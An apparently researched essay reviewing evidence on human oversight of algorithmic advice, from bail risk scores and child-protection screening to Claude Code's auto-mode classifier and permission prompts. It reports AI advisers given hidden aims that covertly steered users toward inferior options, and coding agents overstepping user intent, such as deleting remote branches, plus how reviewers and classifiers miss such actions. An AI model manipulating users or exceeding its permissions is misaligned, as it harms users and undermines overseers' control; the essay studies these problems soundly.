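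Errors are harder to catch when the adviser is trying to mislead. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people rated four options in ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, one had a hidden aim to promote an inferior option, and one had the same aim plus a set of established influence techniques. The advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

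Most participants noticed nothing wrong. In the financial decisions, 97.5% called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87% for the adviser with the plain hidden aim and 79% for the one with influence techniques. In the emotional decisions, participants called the adviser with the plain hidden aim helpful almost as often as the neutral one (86.5% against 87.2%). User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect steering. A bank that monitored its advisory system by asking officers whether they found it useful would probably miss this kind of steering.

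Sometimes the AI system limits which options a person can select. In *Don't blame me* by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations and had up to seven seconds to select an action in each. Everyone saw six actions, but an AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to select from, depending on the group. Participants could also reject all the actions. Those with only one selectable action felt less morally responsible for a crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

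Accuracy improved only in the group with one selectable action, where the person had nothing left to contribute. Those participants rejected that action in 22 of 700 decisions. More rejections would not have helped, because the system was right in every round except the last, which the researchers had rigged to end in a crash whatever anyone did. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that a designer could offer a second option merely for show. Together with the analysts' trial, the experiment suggests that people judge their own authority more by whether they had a choice than by what shaped that choice.

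Expertise seems to protect people on some kinds of task but not others. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud as they did a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result. This fits the analysts' trial, because expertise helps people find errors, and a defensible choice has no errors to find. However, The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

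### When people reject good advice

Older research found the opposite problem. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model perform were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People forgave the human's mistakes more easily than the model's.

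In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. They also forecast better as a result. For an organisation that wants to keep authority with people, this finding is both useful and worrying, since a small right to change the output may make reviewers more accepting of the rest of it.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. So people have no general tendency to obey machines or to distrust them. People who have just seen an algorithm fail tend to avoid it. In the analysts' trial, both options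 in each of the four choices were reasonable, so the agent could never visibly fail on them, which may partly explain why deference was so high.

Medical experiments have also found underuse of AI advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement and treated the predictions as independent of what they had already seen in the image. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

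The same person can easily trust AI advice too much in some cases and too little in others, so this is compatible with the trial in Pakistan, where physicians were too trusting. In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, participants accepted most of the bad advice and rejected much of the good. A physician who can't tell which recommendations are wrong will make both kinds of mistake, and changing how much that physician trusts the AI only exchanges one kind for the other.

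*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content, such as writing. Adding the AI tended to help when the person was better alone, but adding the person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better alone.

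The arithmetic of review explains why. On a yes-or-no question, with $e$ again the AI's error rate, $h$ the reviewer's error-catching rate and $f$ the share of right answers she rejects, she improves on the AI only if

$$e\,h > (1-e)\,f.$$

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who catches half its errors improves accuracy only by rejecting fewer than about 5.6% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%. As the AI becomes more accurate, reviewers have to be much more selective to avoid making the results worse, and in most of the experiments they had only minutes to get used to the AI.

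The average is also a weak guide to any particular arrangement. Most of the experiments used systems much weaker than current ones, often with participants who had no special training. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard when nobody knows in advance which will be better. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she prevents rare disasters.

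Later work with language models found a similar shortfall. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right one of a model's several suggestions. They kept full authority over the decision but missed most of the value of the advice.

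*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tests both whether AI advice helps clinicians and whether clinicians improve on the AI. Clinicians treat a series of simulated sepsis patients with one of three types of AI advice, except on one randomly selected case, which they handle alone. The researchers then compare the quality of the clinicians' decisions with what they would have achieved by always following the AI. None of these 2026 experiments repeats the analysts' trial. The most useful next step would be to run a version of that trial with an agent that has no instructions to argue.

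### From an hour in the laboratory to a year at work

Most of these tasks lasted minutes or hours. Over months, a reviewer learns where an adviser tends to fail, gets used to its successes, and may lose the skill needed to judge it. Some of these changes may raise deference and others lower it, so a first-day result could overstate or understate deference a year later. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. In such experiments, the effect of each piece of advice may depend on all the advice before it, so a single average can hide whether a reviewer is steadily getting better or worse.

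Errors are also much more common in experiments than in working systems. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in three of their six cases, but at a realistic error rate, six cases would usually contain none. A physician who sees bad advice in half of all cases has much more reason to become suspicious than a loan officer who sees it once in 33 files, so the loan officer might catch a smaller share of errors than any short experiment would suggest. On the other hand, a wrong diagnosis in the experiment in Pakistan harmed no real patient, and people may check more carefully when a mistake would hurt someone.

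Finally, the experimenters chose the workload, the rules and the consequences of disagreeing, which at a bank are up to managers. An officer who has to write a justification for departing from the system's advice, but not for following it, may defer far more than she would in a laboratory. If her manager investigates every loan that defaults, she may defer less, or she may defer more because she can blame the system. An experiment on individual officers can't settle which happens, because that depends on how the bank treats them afterwards.

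## Field studies in courts, public agencies and clinics

American judges have worked with computed advice for decades, and researchers have studied thousands of their decisions. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home until trial on a signed promise to return or must first deposit money with the court (cash bail). In dozens of jurisdictions the judge sees the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. Local rules convert the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

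### How far scores moved decisions

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk-assessment tool in a working court, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case but gave the printout to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

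*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from the trial, which came from a single judge. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of cases where the judge did not. Showing the recommendation therefore changed about six decisions in 100, or a little under a fifth of those in which judge and tool would otherwise have disagreed. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives 70% as the rate at which judges followed the PSA in this trial, but that figure is the rate of agreement in cases where the judge did not see the recommendation.

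Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a second trial, in four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. The two papers' case counts give these rates:

| | Dane, advice hidden | Dane, advice shown | Utah, advice hidden | Utah, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
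| Cash bail when it did not | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Judge and tool agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

Utah's judges agreed with the tool less than half the time because they imposed cash bail on most people whatever it recommended. Yet seeing the advice raised agreement by about six percentage points in both Utah and Dane County. Agreement rates alone would wrongly suggest that the Dane County judge deferred to the tool and that Utah's judges ignored it.

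*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final Dane County results. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, access to the PSA reduced release on a signed promise from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, and the trial found no effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that cash bail deterred very few people. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave without cash bail but not with it. At that rate, moving 13 in every 100 people to cash bail would prevent less than one new offence. The trial is good evidence that the scores changed decisions modestly, but it could provide little evidence on whether those changes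 were wise.

The Dane trial may also have understated the tool's influence. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that judges like to treat cases consistently, so a judge who sees a score in only half of them may decide to ignore it. Suppose a judge starts using a score only after seeing it in more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows it in half would find no effect, but introducing it in every case would have a large one. No one has shown that the Dane judge behaved this way, but the trial's design can't rule it out.

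*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the advice given to admissions officers at a selective American university, who saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. Because deliberately showing a misleading score would have been unethical, the researchers trained two models on slightly different past data, checked that they were about equally accurate, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

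That is a small change, but the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants. The data are compatible with an effect of about one percentage point, so showing the higher of the two scores could still have improved an applicant's chances by a quarter. In nearly half of the disagreements, the scores were only one step apart, which gives an officer little reason to change her mind. But if officers had been deferring heavily, the effect should have grown as the gap widened, and it didn't do so consistently. Admission rates did rise steadily with the displayed score, but officers and models mostly favoured the same applicants independently, much as in Dane County.

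### Who takes the blame

Kentucky has scored defendants for risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, it also began recommending that judges not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. If a recommendation only helps judges predict, adding one to a score they already have should not change their decisions.

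Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that increase came from judges who started using the scores only because of the new policy. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although the score could have added little to what a judge already knew about them.

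Albright argues that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability. If a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. But the results would look much the same if judges read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. In either case, real authority went to the officials who decided where "moderate" ended.

Other studies suggest that blame matters too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who face competitive elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they soon returned to their usual rate. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. The algorithm was equally reliable before and after the election, so the judges seem to have been responding to scrutiny.

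Virginia used risk scores in sentencing from the early 2000s. For sex offenders, the scores could only justify longer sentences, but their sentences got shorter. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Judges told them in interviews that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

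Virginia wanted to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants on either side of the risk score's cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for a diversion recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of those recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

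Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chances of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual rise was four points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. An algorithm can't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because a sentence also depends on what the person deserves. A judge who departs from the score because a defendant is young therefore hasn't necessarily made a bad prediction.

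The influence of these tools also faded. Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that more than half of the initial gain in Kentucky had disappeared by early 2016. The Intercept also reported that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. Albright's data end in 2013, so they cover the period when the recommendation was new. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and that there is no sign of over-reliance, which is a fair reading of the court studies. Oberman's model of growing reliance would predict the opposite, but it describes an adviser that works to build reliance, unlike a printout of nine facts.

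### Overriding often and overriding well

A judge who frequently overrides a tool still has real authority. It is harder to establish whether anyone benefits from the overrides, because courts, like lenders, never see what the people they turned down would have done. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) got around this problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic city that assigned bail judges to cases more or less at random.

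The study compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 70%, the algorithm releases the 70% with the lowest scores. Judges therefore do worse on this test if they pick the wrong people to release, but not if they are only more lenient than the tool. How detained defendants would have behaved if released can be estimated because similar defendants went before stricter and more lenient judges.

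By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%.

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

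In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA in every case would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, largely by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. The two studies don't conflict, because they use different tools and measures. A court has to measure its own judges' overrides to know whether they help.

Doctors often override drug-safety alerts, the warnings that appear when they enter a prescription. Most of these alerts follow simple rules and involve no AI. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 53% of alerts, including 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about kidney function. The researchers reviewed samples of these decisions and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only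 12% of the kidney overrides.

Predictive models can also lead clinicians to ignore warnings. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at a Michigan hospital. At the alert level they examined, the model would have flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients while missing two thirds of those who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had the condition. Raji and Liu cite evidence that even a few bad sepsis predictions can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding to warnings. A doctor who has stopped responding keeps full control of the decision but gets no benefit from the system, even when it is right.

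People sometimes catch important errors in algorithmic advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county investigates. A technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some cases. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because the researchers could recalculate the correct scores, this study comes closer to measuring how well people catch errors than any of the court studies do.

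Overriding can make outcomes fairer or less fair, depending on who overrides and why. Lee and colleagues, summarising work by Cheng and colleagues, report that screeners in the same county narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20 percentage points under the algorithm alone to nine. In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Virginia's judges were more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score.

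### A score that changed the discussion

The most encouraging field trial was in child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They have a few minutes per family and investigate about 30% of them. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Using it was voluntary, and teams recorded looking at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

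The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The statistical evidence is moderate (p = 0.068 for injuries and 0.046 for the index). The researchers had specified the six components of the index in advance, but not how they would combine them. A larger result, a 60% drop in the number of children with the most extreme levels of harm, came from an analysis that was not in the original plan.

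Teams with the algorithm's risk score chose different children to investigate at each level of risk than teams without it. They investigated more children who would otherwise have come to harm and fewer who were doing well. They did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often, so anyone checking whether workers followed the algorithm would have missed its influence.

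Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' meeting notes. The score mainly summarised a family's history with the agency, which workers could already look up. When they had the score, teams seem to have spent more of the discussion on the new allegation, the family's structure and recent changes. The algorithm used no details of the new allegation, so a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history might get a high score even if the new report didn't describe abuse or neglect.

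The researchers estimate that investigating strictly by score would have produced worse results than the teams did, though no county was willing or legally able to test that directly. If they are right, the split between cognition and authority worked here as its supporters hope. The algorithm took over part of the cognition, and the workers used the time saved to think harder about the rest.

### Why the advice did not take over

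In the trial where an AI agent argued for randomly chosen methods, the agent shifted analysts' choices by 72 percentage points. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by about six points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

Most of these decision-makers had independent information. A judge who has read the police officer's account, or a social worker who has heard the caller's allegation, can form a view without relying on the score. The analysts had no such source. But independent information can't be the whole explanation, because Utah's judges decided without a hearing or lawyers' arguments and still departed from the recommendation more often than the Dane judge did.

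Professional standing also helps people keep the decision when a tool advises them. The law gives the decision to the judge. Kentucky judges faced no penalty for ignoring the risk score, and Wisconsin's highest court had ruled in *State v. Loomis* that a risk score can't be the deciding factor in a sentence. Colorado's social workers faced no consequences for not using their tool, but the front-desk staff at the German bank were not free to ignore theirs.

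Time per case matters less than one might expect. Bail decisions and child-protection screenings often take only minutes, about as long as a busy loan officer might have. But someone has to open each file and decide, with or without a score, so every case gets those minutes. A loan officer with 60 files waiting, by contrast, may be able to approve the recommended terms with a click.

The scores were also simple. The PSA printout lists its nine inputs, so a judge can quickly see that it contains nothing about a defendant's new job or drug problem. It includes no argument for its recommendation and no replies to objections. The admissions office presented its score as a rough signal of where to direct attention, and Grimon and Mills think it helped that the social workers in their study knew exactly what went into their score. Much less is obviously missing from a persuasive memo written by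 a language model that has read the whole file.

Finally, no tool's output took effect automatically. A judge must sign an order before anyone is released on a PSA recommendation, and the university did not advance or eliminate any applicant because of a score alone. Allegheny County is a partial exception because its screeners sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool, though they still managed to reject wrong scores.

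These features usually occur together, so the studies can't show how much each one contributes. The exception is Kentucky, which kept the same judges, cases and scores and added only a recommendation, after which decisions changed a great deal. An organisation that wants its staff to keep making the decisions might therefore do better to show them a prediction without a suggested action.

People may have stayed independent because the tools weren't very good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that pretrial tools typically score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. Given one defendant who goes on to offend and one who does not, such a tool ranks the first as riskier 64–73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most of the tools are old statistical formulas, and the review found only one working system in criminal justice that used advanced machine learning. In Aghion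 and Tirole's model, a reviewer has good reason to investigate for herself when her adviser often doesn't know the answer. The court studies show that judges keep their authority over a mediocre adviser, but leave open what the same judges would do with one that was right 95% of the time.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Judges who decide every case themselves at least stay in practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered industrial plants where operators lose practice because a computer runs the process and they only watch it. Designers automate the work because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to take over when the computer fails.

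Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills operators need when they have to take over from the computer. Skills decline without use, so an operator who has spent months watching may be clumsy when required to act. Because the computer handles the easy cases, the operator is likely to face a difficult one, and so needs more skill than before. Watching is also hard, because people can't pay close attention for long to a screen on which almost nothing happens. And if the computer makes decisions too fast or too complex for a person to reproduce, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

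*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the first clinical evidence that doctors' skills decline after they start using AI. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the video during a colonoscopy. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

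If exposure to AI caused that drop, doctors working without it were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. All 19 doctors were experienced and had used the system for only a few months. But the study was observational, and the patients or workload may have changed over the same period. A fall that large within months is surprising enough that the study needs repeating elsewhere, preferably with doctors randomly assigned to use AI or not.

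The result matters for oversight even if a hospital never plans to switch the AI off. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided will probably also notice fewer of the ones the AI misses. The hospital would probably detect the decline only if it occasionally tested her without the AI.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of operators in automated plants had learned by running the process by hand, and that the automation depended on skills later operators would never acquire. The Polish doctors had likewise trained without AI, so the researchers could compare their performance with an earlier baseline. Researchers would have no such baseline for a doctor who has used the system since her first day of training.

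## AI agents in software firms and AI laboratories

The scores in the court and child-protection studies had no effect until a person acted on them. Software firms now use AI systems that take actions themselves. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the result, often taking ten or more steps for each instruction. The simplest way to keep a person in charge is a *permission prompt*, in which the agent asks the user to approve one action before taking it. The proposed action is only advice until the user clicks "approve".

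### How Claude Code stopped asking

Anthropic's Claude Code is the best-documented example. It originally asked for approval of every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this default was safe but prevented users from leaving the agent to do a large task unattended.

Users could avoid the permission prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but each new capability needed configuring and many tasks needed outside access. They could also turn the prompts off. Users who kept the prompts rarely refused one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93%, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%.

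Many users also gave standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

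In auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier decides whether to approve each proposed action. Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional preview, then made it the default for new sessions on its paid individual and Team plans from August 14, 2026, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without being checked by the classifier, since users can undo such edits. Most other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, go through a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and the classifier reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two steps together blocked 0.4%. The classifier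 sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

In Baum and Laux's terms, auto mode moves the user from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and the classifier becomes the gate. Any command the classifier allows is a binding output.

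### What 1,053 testers let through

Most approval prompts are probably for harmless commands, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often errors are caught.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

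| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped about 15% of the dangerous commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Presumably some commands are hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

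Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the vendor chose the timing at random, some of the drop could be because the testers who got through 50 prompts differed from the rest. But one would expect a drop if people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless.

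The code wasn't the testers' own and no real project depended on it, so they may have read less carefully than an engineer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also makes the product and benefits if customers accept the new default. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many harmless ones the testers would have refused.

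The 89% figure may also overstate the classifier's performance, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

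In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing.

People can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of those, slightly more than an automated reviewer (about 54%).

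The task probably explains the difference more than the people do. Yan's participants saw 18 requests about everyday matters, more than a third of them bad. Anthropic's testers saw a long run of technical commands with one bad one somewhere in the middle, which is closer to a programmer's working day. So the 13.6% is better evidence about that kind of prompt than about what people can catch in general.

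Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, keeping those decisions for themselves. The agent still carried out 148 unrequested actions, 133 of them because a participant approved them when asked.

### Whether authority passed to a machine or moved up a level

The change in default might mean that authority over what an agent does has passed from people to a machine, or that people now make only the large decisions, like a manager who sets a budget but doesn't approve each purchase.

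Claude Code users treat large decisions differently from small ones. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. In the roughly 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Experience seems to strengthen the pattern. Earlier usage records show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which is consistent with a move from approving actions to monitoring them.

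A Stanford team studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude in a pilot that let outside researchers analyse usage data and publish their results. More than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Anthropic reports that people still set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations. It notes that the pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so the results reveal little about how firms divide work between people and AI.

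These figures show that people are engaged, but not that they catch bad plans. Rejecting a plan is easy, and a user may do it just to ask for a change. The planning figures come from an AI model that read each transcript and attributed every decision to the user or to Claude. The model can't easily detect the kind of influence found in the analysts' trial, where people made choices the agent had argued for and later explained them as their own.

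Deciding on a goal also does not settle what the agent may do to reach it. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused versions of the code. The agent decided what the clean-up would cover and set out to delete branches from the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Some authority has also gone to Anthropic, which writes the classifier's instructions, including more than twenty default rules on what to block. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and a user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Users can edit many of the rules, and administrators can turn auto mode off. But most people keep default settings, so in practice Anthropic decides many cases in advance,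 much as managers do at the German bank with the traffic lights.

In ordinary programming, the evidence better supports the view that authority has moved up a level, since people still choose the task and can undo a bad edit. That view fits less well when a single command can do permanent damage. The decision to run such a command has passed to a machine, though the tester study suggests that many users had been making it in name only.

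Some engineers still make those decisions themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three of Anthropic's customers. One at the payroll and benefits company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's work, he reads each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they aren't typical, but they sensibly kept the decisions where a mistake would be hard to reverse or would affect someone else.

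### What users of other agents report

Other developers have also made it easier to approve actions in bulk. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot let users approve a single action or give broader permission for a session, and Codex has its own automatic review mode. Researchers have used surveys and interviews to study how people use such options across several products.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful reading defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

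Much of this behaviour was selective. About 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator access. Aghion and Tirole's reviewer likewise spends effort where she expects it to matter. Selective review works only if dangerous requests look dangerous, and often they don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had allowed every action automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

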